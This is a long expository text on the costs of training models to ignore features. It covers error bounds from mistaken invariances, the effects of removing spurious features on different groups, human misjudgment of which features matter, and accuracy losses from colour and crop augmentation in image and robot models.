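Here $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$, $f(x)$ is its correct label and $h(x)$ is the model's answer. The invariance divides the inputs into sets, and the model must give the same answer for every input in a set. For example, if the model has to ignore whether an image is upside down, each set contains an image and its upside-down version.

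The model has to choose one label $y$ for a whole set $O$, and it is then wrong on every input in $O$ that has a different right label. It does best with the *majority label*, the one that covers the most probability in the set. The remaining error is what Wang and colleagues call the *total dissent*:

$$k(O) = \min_y \sum_{x \in O} p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[f(x) \neq y],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Since every input belongs to exactly one set, the error on the whole task is the sum of the errors on the sets, and so

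$$\mathrm{err}(h) \;\ge\; \sum_O k(O).$$

A flexible enough model can reach this minimum by giving each set its majority label, but no model with the invariance can go below it. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. (For continuous inputs the sums become integrals. If the model predicts a number and the loss is squared error, the best answer for a set is its average, and the minimum loss comes from the variance within the sets.)

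In the paper's smallest example, the invariance sorts four inputs into two pairs. The inputs in one pair have the same label, so that pair adds no error. The inputs in the other pair have different labels and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, so the model is wrong at least 30% of the time, even if it chooses the label of the likelier input.

In a larger, invented example, a model must choose between a standard dose (A) and a reduced dose (B) for each of 1,000 prescriptions. The feature $s$ is poor kidney function, which 200 of the patients have. For 700 patients, 140 of them with $s$, other features alone determine the dose. The remaining 300 need a drug that the kidneys clear, so the right label is A for the 240 without $s$ and B for the 60 with $s$.

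| Cases | With $s$ | Without $s$ | Errors of the best model that ignores $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose does not depend on $s$ | 140 | 560 | 0 |
| Dose depends on $s$ | 60 (all B) | 240 (all A) | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 60 |

The best model that ignores $s$ answers A in all 300 of these cases. It is right 94% of the time, but its 60 errors are all among the 200 patients with $s$, so it is wrong for 30% of them. Changing $s$ in a patient's record never changes the output, so the model passes the invariance test. With ten times as many cases of the same kind, it would make ten times as many errors.

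This assumes that nothing else in the record reveals $s$ among the 300. If most patients over 85 had poor kidneys, for example, a model could answer B for that age group and avoid some of the errors without using $s$.

More generally, suppose $s$ determines which of two labels is right in a fraction $q$ of cases, and a fraction $m$ of those cases have $s$. A model that ignores $s$ then has a minimum error of $q \cdot \min(m, 1-m)$, which is $0.3 \times 0.2 = 6\%$ here. Overall accuracy looks better when $s$ is rarer. If only 3 of the 300 patients had poor kidneys, the model would be 99.7% accurate and still give all 3 the wrong dose.

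The model's confidence may not help either. Since 240 of the 300 cases are A, a model that ignores $s$ could report 80% confidence in A for every case. That figure is right on average, but the model is always right for patients without $s$ and always wrong for those with it. Confidence can also be wrong on average. Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, where they made a network ignore height when classifying points arranged in spirals at two heights. When ignoring height was wrong for most of the data, the network's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by up to about 25 percentage points on average. They designed the data to show that this could happen, so the figure is not typical.

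### How close real networks come to the minimum

Wang and colleagues tested the bound on printed digits, using a network that had to give the same answer when an image was mirrored or rotated by any multiple of 90 degrees. The 6s and 9s make up a fifth of the digits, and the network should get half of them wrong, which limits its accuracy to 90%. It reached 92.5%, probably because a rotated 9 doesn't exactly match a 6 in some fonts. An ordinary network reached 96.6%. As the theory predicts, the loss was concentrated in the 6s and 9s. Accuracy fell from 95% to 63% on 6s and from 96% to 76% on 9s, while accuracy on 8s rose from 94% to 96%.

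With handwritten digits, the largest drop was on 2s, from 98.6% to 91.8%, because a mirrored 2 can look like a 5. A developer who had thought only about 6s and 9s would have missed this.

The same researchers trained a simulated robot whose actions had to mirror whenever the scene was mirrored. This suited a stacking task. In a sorting task, where a red cube had to go left and a yellow triangle right, the robot could not distinguish left from right, so it could do no better than chance. If stacking makes up a fraction $c$ of the tasks, the formula limits the success rate to $0.5 + 0.5c$, and the measured rates were close to this limit. An ordinary network's success rate hardly changed with the mix of tasks.

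A mistaken invariance can hurt performance even when the bound is zero. In another version of the sorting task, the two sides of the workspace were different shades of grey, so the mirror image of a scene never occurred and the mirror-symmetric network never had to give two real inputs the same answer. It could in principle have sorted perfectly, but it first had to learn which shade belonged to which side. It succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the ordinary network.

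An overseer has to weigh these losses against what an invariance gains. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) includes a test where the label depended on the median, spread and range of 16 numbers, so their order was irrelevant. With 1,000 training examples, a model that ignored order got 97.4% right and an unconstrained one got 75.6%. With 100,000 examples, the figures were 99.4% and 91.8%. The gain from a correct invariance shrank from about 22 points to about 8 as the data grew, but the minimum error from a mistaken one stays the same however much data there is. An invariance that is wrong in 6% of cases could therefore help a developer with 1,000 examples and hurt one with a million.

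An invariance can help even when it only roughly fits the task. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) tested networks on estimating how far a group of toy ducks had turned between two pictures. When they distorted the pictures to mimic conditions such as a tilted camera, a network with built-in rotation symmetry still beat an ordinary one, especially with little data. In another version, the correct answer reversed the direction of the turn whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. The symmetric network could not use that relation, which limited its accuracy to 62.5%.

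The gain seems to depend on the constraint fitting the task. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) reports a small exploratory experiment on networks that averaged their answers over several rotated copies of each input. With the wrong angle between copies, the network did worse than one with no constraint.

### Removing a feature that adds no information

For the 300 patients, $s$ supplied information found nowhere else in the record. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed that removing a feature can reduce accuracy even when the other features fully determine the right answer. Ignoring such a feature is not a mistaken invariance, since changing it alone never changes the right answer.

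The loss arises when a model has more features than training examples. Many rules then fit the training data perfectly, and the training method determines which one the model learns. Khani and Liang study linear regression and assume training picks the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights, as a common training method does in this setting.

In their simplest example, two features $z_1$ and $z_2$ determine both the target $y$ and the spurious feature $s$:

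$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s = z_1 + \alpha z_2 .$$

There is one training example, with $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, and therefore $s = 1$ and $y = 2$.

Without $s$, the model must give $z_1$ a weight of 2 to fit the example. Any weight on $z_2$ would fit equally well, so the smallest choice is 0, and the model predicts

$$\hat y = 2z_1 .$$

With $s$, only the weights on $z_1$ and $s$ have to add up to 2. Giving each a weight of 1 makes the sum of squares 2 instead of 4, so this model predicts

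$$\hat y = z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2 .$$

The true weight on $z_2$ is 2. The model without $s$ is off by 2, and the model with $s$ is off by $|\alpha - 2|$. Removing $s$ therefore increases the error when $|\alpha - 2| < 2$, that is, when $0 < \alpha < 4$. At $\alpha = 2$ the model with $s$ has the correct weight on $z_2$, even though $z_2$ never varied in its training data. At $\alpha = -1$ it is off by 3, so removing $s$ reduces the error.

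The single example contains no information about $z_2$, so each model relies on an assumption. The model without $s$ implicitly assumes that $z_2$ has no effect on the target, while the model with $s$ assumes that $z_2$ affects the target the way it affects $s$. The second assumption may be better or worse than the first.

Khani and Liang prove a general version for any number of features and examples. Let $u_y$ and $u_s$ be the parts of $y$ and $s$ that come from directions missing from the training data (here $2z_2$ and $\alpha z_2$), and let $w$ be the weight the model puts on $s$. Removing $s$ increases the average squared error exactly when

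$$w^2\,\mathbb{E}[u_s^2] \;<\; 2w\,\mathbb{E}[u_y u_s].$$

With $w = 1$ this becomes $\alpha^2 < 4\alpha$, which is the same condition on $\alpha$ as before.

This condition averages over test cases, so the same removal can help one group of people and harm another. Suppose there is a third feature, with $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$ and $s = z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, and the one training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = z_3 = 0$. The model with $s$ predicts $2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$, which has the correct coefficient for $z_2$ but the wrong sign for $z_3$. Removing $s$ then harms groups whose members differ mainly in $z_2$ and helps groups whose members differ mainly in $z_3$.

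We can't predict the effect of removing $s$ just from how $s$ relates to the label. Khani and Liang prove that removing $s$ can increase the error even in balanced data, where $s$ and the label are independent in both training and testing.

### Which groups gained and lost

Khani and Liang then trained neural networks to judge from photographs whether celebrities were wearing lipstick. One network also received an entry recording whether the person wore earrings, which often go with lipstick. They used only 1,000 labelled photographs and averaged the results over 50 runs. In the last column of the table, an answer counts as correct only if it is right both when the earrings entry is set to yes and when it is set to no.

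| Group | Share of photos | Accuracy with the entry | Accuracy without it | With the entry, at its worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 66.7% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 58.7% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 33.3% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 79.6% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 76.4% |

Removing the entry reduced overall accuracy by only one point. But people with earrings and no lipstick gained 26 points, and people with both lost 11. Here the smallest group benefited from the removal, whereas in the prescription example the minority bore all the errors, so overseers cannot assume that ignoring a feature always favours or always harms the smaller group. (Earrings could still be visible in the photographs, so the second network was not fully blind to them.)

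The other main experiment used Wikipedia comments that human raters had marked as toxic or not. Khani and Liang replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a neutral marker and trained a simpler model on 500 labelled comments. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest gap in accuracy between terms shrank from 70 points to 28 for toxic comments and from 21 to 2 for harmless ones. Accuracy changed most for comments containing "gay". It rose by 19 points on the harmless ones, which the model wrongly flagged less often, and fell by 40 points on the toxic ones, which it missed more often.

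Some of that loss is probably permanent. Khani and Liang found comments that are toxic with one identity term and harmless with another, so a model that ignores the term can't classify both correctly. They also found comments with doubtful labels, such as one marked toxic for saying that a user is gay. A model that ignores the word won't predict such a label, which will lower its measured accuracy.

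The loss in accuracy from removing a redundant feature should shrink as training data accumulate, because fewer directions in feature space remain unseen. Khani and Liang saw this with pairs of handwritten digits. The task was to name the left digit, and the spurious feature was the right digit's label, which matched the left digit's label 90% of the time. With 1,000 labelled examples, removing this feature reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%, and the gap narrowed as they added examples.

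### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

With several spurious features, a model can spread its weight among them. Khani and Liang's example has a target $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3$ and two spurious features, $s_1 = z_1 - 3z_2$ and $s_2 = z_1 - 3z_3$. The only training example again has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = z_3 = 0$. The smallest weights that fit it are $2/3$ each on $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$.

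If the overseer removes $s_2$, the weight on $s_1$ rises from $2/3$ to 1, and the implied weight on $z_2$, which should be 2, falls from $-2$ to $-3$. The model then makes larger errors for people who differ mainly in $z_2$, but smaller errors for those who differ mainly in $z_3$.

They found a similar but small effect in the photographs. A network that received both hair colour and earrings was 68.5% accurate at the worst setting of the earrings entry, and without hair colour its accuracy fell to 66.7%. For people with earrings and no lipstick, who already had the lowest accuracy, it fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, later reported the same pattern on two image benchmarks, UrbanCars and ImageNet, where reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. An overseer who removes a single feature and then tests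 only for that feature would not notice this increase.

### What keeping the feature risks

The same experiments also strongly support removal. At the worst setting of the spurious feature, the accuracy of the models that used it fell from 83.5% to 66.7% on the photographs, from 90.1% to 74.9% on the comments, and from 92.7% to 47.3% on the paired digits. The models that did not use the feature lost no accuracy. Khani and Liang prove that, in their linear setting, removal always gives the lower error at the worst setting of the feature.

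The measure is harsh because it uses the most damaging value for each case, and few real changes in the data would be that bad. Still, a 45-point drop on the digits is a lot to risk for a gain of 0.6.

Khani and Liang also tested a way to get most of the benefit of the feature without depending on it, called *robust self-training*. It needs a large set of unlabelled examples, and works like this:

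1. Train a model with the spurious feature on the labelled examples.
2. Use that model to label the unlabelled examples.
3. Train a new model, without the spurious feature, on both sets.

In the linear setting, with enough unlabelled examples, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the old one. In the example with $\alpha$, it learns $2z_1 + \alpha z_2$ from $z_1$ and $z_2$ without using $s$. Because it also repeats the old model's mistakes, it does no better than plain removal if $\alpha$ is $-1$.

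In practice, self-training recovered all the lost accuracy on the paired digits (92.7%), most of it on the photographs (83.2%) and about half on the comments (89.6%). On the photographs, it also kept accuracy for the earrings-only group at 58.7%, compared with 33.3% for the model that used the entry. The linear theory does not predict this result.

This works only if the other features contain the information. For the 300 patients who need the kidney drug, the first model would correctly label new cases A or B according to $s$. The second model would then be trained on identical records with different labels, so it would predict the majority label and return to 94%.

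### When an invariance is worth its cost

The permanent loss depends on how often the feature matters, through $q \cdot \min(m, 1-m)$. Whether that loss is worth accepting also depends on how unstable the feature's link to the label is.

In ordinary tabular data, the links between an outcome and features that don't cause it are often stable enough to use for prediction. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) examined 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and politics. In every task, models restricted to features that almost certainly cause the outcome, according to research and expert advice, were less accurate than models with every feature. This was true both on familiar data and in new settings, such as a different population. Adding features that the outcome causes, such as high blood pressure when predicting diabetes, improved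 accuracy in new settings. The paper's simulations suggest that the data must change a great deal before models restricted to causes become the more accurate ones.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, found that in the three tasks with the largest differences, many of the excluded features had kept nearly the same link to the outcome across settings. Some of the supposed causes, including place of birth and race in a task about income, had not. In their simulation, the model with all the features did better when the non-causal features kept their link to the outcome, and the model restricted to causes did better when that link reversed. So Nastl and Hardt's restriction seems to have mostly discarded stable information, and it would probably have done better if the discarded links had reversed.

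An overseer who has some labelled cases from the new setting can compare the candidate models on them. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues show that the better of two models can be reliably identified once their errors differ by more than roughly $\log(M)/n$, where $M$ is the number of candidate models and $n$ the number of labelled cases. Below that, no method can reliably pick the better one. When the difference is too small to detect, choosing the worse model adds little to the average error, but it can still add a lot for a few people.

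The prescription example shows how the stability of the link and the burden of the errors combine. Suppose some hospitals use a version of the kidney drug that needs no adjustment, so the right label there is A for all 300 patients. A model that learned to use $s$ makes no errors where the old rule holds and 60 where it fails, and the reverse is true for a model that ignores $s$. If the rule fails in a fraction $p$ of hospitals, and their patients are otherwise similar, ignoring $s$ gives fewer errors on average when $p > 1/2$.

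Both models make their errors on people with poor kidneys, but the model that ignores $s$ gives them too much of the drug and the model that uses it gives them too little. If an overdose does nine times as much harm as an underdose, ignoring $s$ does less harm only when $9(1-p) < p$, so the rule would have to fail in more than 90% of hospitals.

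## Why do people misjudge which features matter?

The kidney drug calculation assumed that the overseer already suspected kidney function could change the dose. Often nobody suspects the relevant feature, or people confidently suspect the wrong one. Psychologists documented this in the 1960s by studying how clinicians read personality tests.

### Seeing links that are not there

In the Draw-a-Person test, a patient draws human figures and a clinician infers personality traits from details of the drawings, called signs. Chapman and Chapman (1967) asked clinical psychologists which signs went with which traits. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) reports that 91% of the clinicians said that unusual eyes indicate suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large or emphasised head indicates intelligence. Many earlier studies had tested such links and contradicted them.

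The Chapmans then showed students drawings, each paired with two statements about the man who drew it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. They had assigned the statements at random, so no feature of the drawings went with any trait. The students still reported the same links as the clinicians, including broad shoulders with manliness and odd eyes with suspicion. Since the students had no patients, the clinicians probably had not learned these links from theirs. Both groups seem to have started from an everyday association between eyes and suspicion and then thought they saw it in the drawings.

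A second study (1969) used the Rorschach inkblot test and signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatry still classed as a disorder. Clinicians again agreed on certain signs, and students again linked those signs to homosexuality in materials where the true correlation was zero. The Chapmans also reported that clinicians seldom named the few signs that research had supported. When an overseer decides what a model should ignore, missing a valid sign is more dangerous than accepting an invalid one, because the model then never uses the valid one.

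Training in a test may not stop people from seeing links that aren't there. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Dowling and Graham with the MMPI, a personality questionnaire scored on ten scales. Participants studied scale names paired with statements about behaviour, such as "sleeps whenever possible". No statement was paired with one scale more often than another. Undergraduates still reported a link for six of the ten statements, and graduate students who had taken a course on the MMPI reported one for nine.

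Much of the trouble lies in how people count. To judge whether a feature and an outcome are linked, one needs four numbers: how often both occur, how often each occurs without the other, and how often neither does. People rely mostly on the first, as Watts and colleagues explain, and so they see links that aren't there. The same habit can hide a real link when the feature is rare. Take an invented clinic with 1,000 patients:

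| | Relapsed | Did not relapse |
|---|---|---|
| With the symptom | 5 | 5 |
| Without the symptom | 99 | 891 |

Half the patients with the symptom relapsed, compared with a tenth of the others. But a doctor thinking back over the 104 relapses would remember only five patients with the symptom and might well call it irrelevant.

### Not knowing what one relied on

People are also unreliable judges of which features influenced their own decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet none of them mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly, virtually all the shoppers denied that position had influenced them.

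The shoppers were right that position has nothing to do with the quality of stockings, but they didn't realize it had affected their choice. Masks and similar annotations used in training often rely on people's accounts of their own reasoning, which can have the same gap. A radiologist could use a feature to read a scan correctly, then leave it out when asked to mark what counted. The stocking study doesn't prove that this happens with skilled judgments, but it makes it unwise to treat an annotator's explanation as a complete list of the features they used.

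Some language datasets allow a more direct test because annotators mark the words that justify their label (a *rationale*). A developer who trains a model to rely only on the rationale is treating every unmarked word as irrelevant. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested whether the marked words were enough by comparing models' predictions from those words alone with predictions from the full text. Across various datasets and models, the human rationales did not necessarily do well.

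An annotator could easily leave out something necessary. Suppose a review reads: "I expected to hate this. I was wrong." Someone asked to mark the decisive words might choose "I was wrong", which could just as well come from a bad review. But a rationale may also score poorly because a model trained on whole passages handles fragments badly. Carton and colleagues therefore retrained models and adjusted their measures for each model's baseline behaviour. A poor score is a reason to look for missing context, but it doesn't prove that the annotator overlooked any.

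### What grading schemes leave out

Professions build their judgments about which features matter into grading schemes, which can outlast the people who devised them. Pathologists grade breast tumours by three features of the *epithelial* cells, the cells that become cancerous: whether they form tubules, how abnormal their nuclei look, and how many of the cells are dividing. Patey and Scarff showed in 1928 that these features help predict survival. Later pathologists refined the scheme but never added features of the *stroma*, the supporting tissue around the cancer cells.

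Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, looked for useful features without starting from the pathologists' list. Most earlier image-analysis programs measured a few features that experts had chosen, mainly of epithelial nuclei, so they were unlikely to find anything in the stroma. The new program, C-Path, divided each microscope image into small regions and classified them as epithelium or stroma. It then measured 6,642 features, many describing how neighbouring objects relate to each other, and used them to predict whether the patient survived five years.

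The researchers built the model on images from 248 Dutch patients and tested it on 286 patients from Vancouver. In both groups, it separated patients with better survival from those with worse survival. Eleven features contributed most reliably, and three of these described the stroma. A model restricted to those three predicted survival in Vancouver about as well as the full model.

The most influential stromal feature was high when stroma and epithelium formed large separate areas, as they do in a normal breast, and low when thin cords of cancer cells ran through the stroma. Patients with high values tended to live longer. Another feature linked inflammatory cells in the stroma to worse survival, as other researchers had reported.

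Beck and colleagues also say that the three stromal features predicted survival better than the eight epithelial ones. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because it is a difference in statistical significance (p = 0.004 against p = 0.02) in one group of 286 people. The program analysed only tiny samples of each tumour, 0.6 mm across, and when a patient had two samples, the predictions from them agreed only 69% of the time. When the researchers trained the program to tell epithelium from stroma using only Dutch images, its predictions for Vancouver were no longer statistically significant. The finding that the stroma carries some information about survival is better supported, partly because earlier research had linked other properties of it to prognosis. Pathologists' grading scheme left out the stroma, though they had not exactly declared it irrelevant.

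### Training on pain instead of grades

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses a study by Pierson and colleagues (2021) of a similar omission in knee X-rays. Radiologists rate osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago with white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Researchers had tended to attribute the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

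That conclusion holds only if the grade captures everything in the knee that causes pain. Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network mainly to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone, then tested it on 1,295 patients who were not in the training data. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients' scores. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1. The table gives these reductions as shares of the original gap, with the same comparison for income and education.

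| Gap in reported pain | Share explained by the radiologists' grade | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower-income and other patients | 16% | 32% |
| Patients without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The researchers found that the network predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups, so race can't be all it detected. If it had only recognised a patient's race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients, its score would have "explained" the racial gap without the network detecting anything wrong with the knee.

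Their retraining experiment is stronger evidence. A network trained without any Black patients could not learn that Black patients report more pain, yet it still explained roughly a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse datasets explained on average 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers attribute the difference to what networks can learn about knees from diverse data, which is plausible, though some of the difference could come from recognising race.

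It is also unclear what the network detected. Grote and Keeling object that the study assumes the pain has causes inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. For example, a mark on an X-ray could come from years of heavy work, which could also cause pain in other ways. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade.

An earlier study, *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers* (Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues, 2018), found no advantage for automated measurements. It used X-rays from 2,756 people to test how well different measurements separated those with knee pain from those without. Among people who gave the same answer about pain on three occasions, expert readers' grades scored 73.9% and the best automated system scored 73.1%, where 50% is chance.

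The two results conflict less than they seem to. Minciullo and colleagues compared their system with a full set of expert grades from two views of the knee, including the size of bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint at several places. Pierson and colleagues mainly compared their network with a single summary grade, so some of its advantage may come from details that radiologists can see but the grade omits. Minciullo's system was also limited to measurements of shape and texture around the outlines of the bones, and that study did not examine racial gaps. Still, standard X-ray features together with the grade accounted for only 73% of the variation in the predictions of Pierson's network, so the network was probably using something that radiologists do not routinely score.

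The breast and knee studies show experts overlooking features. Neither study involved a model trained to ignore those features, so they don't measure how much damage such training does, but they do show how it could start. If a developer had trained a network to reproduce the radiologists' grades, it would have learned to ignore any features the grades didn't reflect, and a test against more of the same grades would have counted that as success.

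### Choosing causes by hand

A person who selects features carefully can still discard useful ones. On Nastl and Hardt's 16 prediction tasks, models that used all the features beat models that used only causal ones, in both old and new settings. The researchers judged which features were causal by reading the literature and, on some tasks, consulting a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected the feature.

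For diabetes, this left four of 25 features: sex, education, marital status and whether the person used to smoke. Obesity did not qualify, although it is a well-known risk factor, because insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. For predicting deaths in hospital, five of 7,491 features remained. With so few features, the models in seven of the 16 tasks did little more than predict the most common outcome every time.

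The comparison therefore shows that "almost certainly a cause" is a poor rule for deciding which features a model may use, not that the researchers were wrong about causes. A looser selection, which also admitted features that plausibly affect the outcome or that both affect it and respond to it, did better than the strict one on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. It kept 17 features for diabetes, including obesity. Much of the loss seems to come from requiring near-certainty that a feature is a cause.

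Nastl and Hardt expected to have misclassified some features, so they checked whether a few mistakes could have produced the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the looser selection, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. In new settings, the full set did at least as well as the smaller ones, except in a task about whether a student would answer a question correctly. Some smaller sets did better there, and all of them left out the skill that the question tested (rounding, for instance). That skill seems an obvious cause of getting the question right, and the researchers could not explain why leaving it out helped.

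How far the result extends depends on how the setting changes. In these tasks, the changes were naturally occurring ones, such as a move to a different group of patients. Nastl and Hardt point out that if two settings contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, and the outcome for each kind is equally likely in both, then the best possible predictor is the same in both, so discarding features gains nothing.

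Suppose a lender's model favors applicants who fill in an optional box on the form, because they tend to repay their loans. Once applicants learn this, everyone fills in the box and it no longer predicts repayment. None of the 16 tasks tested for this kind of deliberate manipulation, so the study offers little reassurance to an overseer who expects people to game a feature.

### Sorting the errors

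Sometimes nobody perceives the feature. A pathologist can't judge by eye how much the brightness of stromal regions varies relative to their neighbours. *Emerging Tools for Computer-Aided Diagnosis and Prognostication* (Ritter and Margulies, 2014) notes that traditional quantitative techniques could not pick up some of C-Path's features either. An overseer who doesn't perceive a feature makes no decision about it and leaves no record of one. The model ignores the feature because the labels or measurements leave it out.

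In other cases the feature matters only in contexts the overseer hasn't seen. If some form of knee damage was rare among the patients Kellgren and Lawrence used to develop their scale, they had little reason to include it, and the scale may have served those patients well. The mistake came later, when doctors applied the scale to other populations without asking whether the same features were enough.

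A feature can also be necessary without being sufficient. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares punctuation in a review with negation words such as "not". Both may correlate with the label in ways a developer dislikes. A model can safely ignore the punctuation, which has no bearing on what the reviewer thought. But it needs the "not" to understand "not bad", even though the word alone doesn't determine whether a review is positive. An overseer who catches a model treating every "not" as a complaint is right to call that a shortcut, but making the model ignore the word would cause a different error. The model needs to learn how "not" combines with the words around it.

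Some features stand in for something that nobody has measured. In the knee data, race predicted pain even among patients with the same grade. The network's reading of the X-ray accounted for part of that link, so race had probably been standing in for damage that the grade missed. An overseer could reasonably object that race doesn't make a knee hurt, but if a developer deletes such a feature before anyone has measured what it stands for, the model may lose its only information about the real cause.

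Finally, people mistake a value judgment for a fact. Grote and Keeling cite research in which clinicians falsely believed that Black people have thicker skin and less sensitive nerve endings, and they report that Black patients get weaker pain medication than white patients with the same symptoms. These findings are a good reason to forbid a treatment model from using race, but a measure that leaves race out doesn't necessarily work equally well for everyone. The radiologists' grade doesn't use race, and it accounted for only 9% of the extra pain that Black patients reported.

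## What happened when image models were trained to ignore colour, framing and small changes?

Developers routinely train image models to ignore certain features. They recolour and crop training images because this raises average accuracy, or they train a model to withstand small changes to its input. Other researchers have since measured what these models can no longer do.

### Colour

*Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* found that encoders trained with stronger colour changes keep less colour information and do worse on images of flowers and food. The researchers measured the loss of colour information by estimating how much each encoder's representation revealed about an image's colour histogram, a tally of how much of each colour the image contains.

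Their remedy keeps the colour changes and adds a second task. A small extra network receives the representations of two copies of an image and has to predict how differently the program cropped and coloured them. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{match}} + \lambda L_{\text{difference}} .$$

The first term pulls the two copies together, as before. The second term grows when the representations no longer contain the information the extra network needs. The two terms are compatible because the first applies to the output of a further network on top of the encoder. That further network can discard colour even though the encoder has kept it.

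With a small encoder, this raised accuracy on flowers from 59.2% to 72.2% and on food from 34.0% to 41.6%. A larger encoder, trained on ImageNet photographs, gained less (88.1% to 90.7% on flowers, 61.5% to 65.6% on food). Encoders trained with labels gained about two points on each task, because ordinary training also gives every recoloured copy the same label. Some of these gains probably have little to do with colour. The extra network also predicted cropping, and the small encoder improved by 6.5 points on indoor scenes, where colour is presumably a weaker clue.

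*What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* proposes a separate output for each kind of alteration. Suppose the alterations are rotation and recolouring. The program makes three copies of a photograph. The second has the same rotation as the first but different colours, and the third has the same colours as the first but a different rotation. The output for rotation treats the first two copies as a match and the third as a different image. The output for colour matches the first and third instead, and treats the second as different. Both outputs draw on the same encoder, so it has to keep both kinds of information.

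In the clearest test, which used rotation, a simple classifier built on an ordinary encoder identified which of four orientations a photograph had 61.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Training the encoder to ignore random rotation as well lowered this to 43.3%, and lowered accuracy in recognising 100 kinds of object by 1.6 points. When the encoder had a separate output for rotation, the classifier identified 65.2% of orientations correctly, and object recognition was only 0.8 points below the ordinary encoder's.

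When the researchers gave both colour and rotation their own outputs, accuracy in naming about a thousand species rose from 36.2% to 44.0%, and accuracy on birds rose from 36.7% to 39.6%. The encoder's accuracy on the original 100 classes fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.2%, but a version that passed all the separate outputs to the classifier avoided that loss.

Both remedies keep the colour information, so whoever builds a classifier later can decide whether it matters. That seems right for an encoder whose uses nobody knows yet. Artificial recolouring may also be unnecessary if the copies already vary realistically. In *A Mutual Information Perspective on Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models* (2025), a generative model produced the copies in various plausible colours, and dropping the artificial recolouring raised accuracy in every comparison.

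Recent robots show the same loss in a more serious form. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written command into robot movements. A developer might randomly recolour the training images to help such a model cope with changes in lighting. The researchers did this over the full range of hues, so a ball could take on any colour while the command still called it red and the correct movement stayed the same.

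On two of the three groups of simulated benchmark tasks, the model trained on recoloured images did about as well as one trained without them (79.4% against 81.2%, and 89.8% against 89.4%). It did worse on the third (50.2% against 58.4%), but it kept working under lighting changes that made the other model fail completely. A developer who saw only these results would probably have been satisfied.

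The researchers then gave a real robot arm a red ball and a blue ball of the same shape and told it which to pick. In 80 trials, a model trained without recolouring succeeded 78.8% of the time, and the model trained with it succeeded at most 48.8% of the time. A robot that could not see colour but made no other mistakes would succeed in about half the trials. The model trained with recolouring could also do up to 90.5% of its tasks from greyscale images, which is good evidence that it had stopped using colour.

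Watanabe and colleagues fixed this by leaving hue alone and varying only saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The success rate with the two balls rose to 95.0%, well above the rate for the model with no alterations. The developer was right that four of the five settings were irrelevant, and the mistake was including hue.

### Framing

The most common alteration in image training is the *random resized crop*, which cuts out a rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the image, enlarges it to the standard size and keeps the label. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, trained the same network with and without such crops on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Cropping raised average accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%. But in a typical comparison between a model trained with cropping and one trained without, accuracy fell in 12.3% of the classes.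 The largest losses were 22.0 points for "cassette player" and 21.2 for "maillot", a kind of swimsuit.

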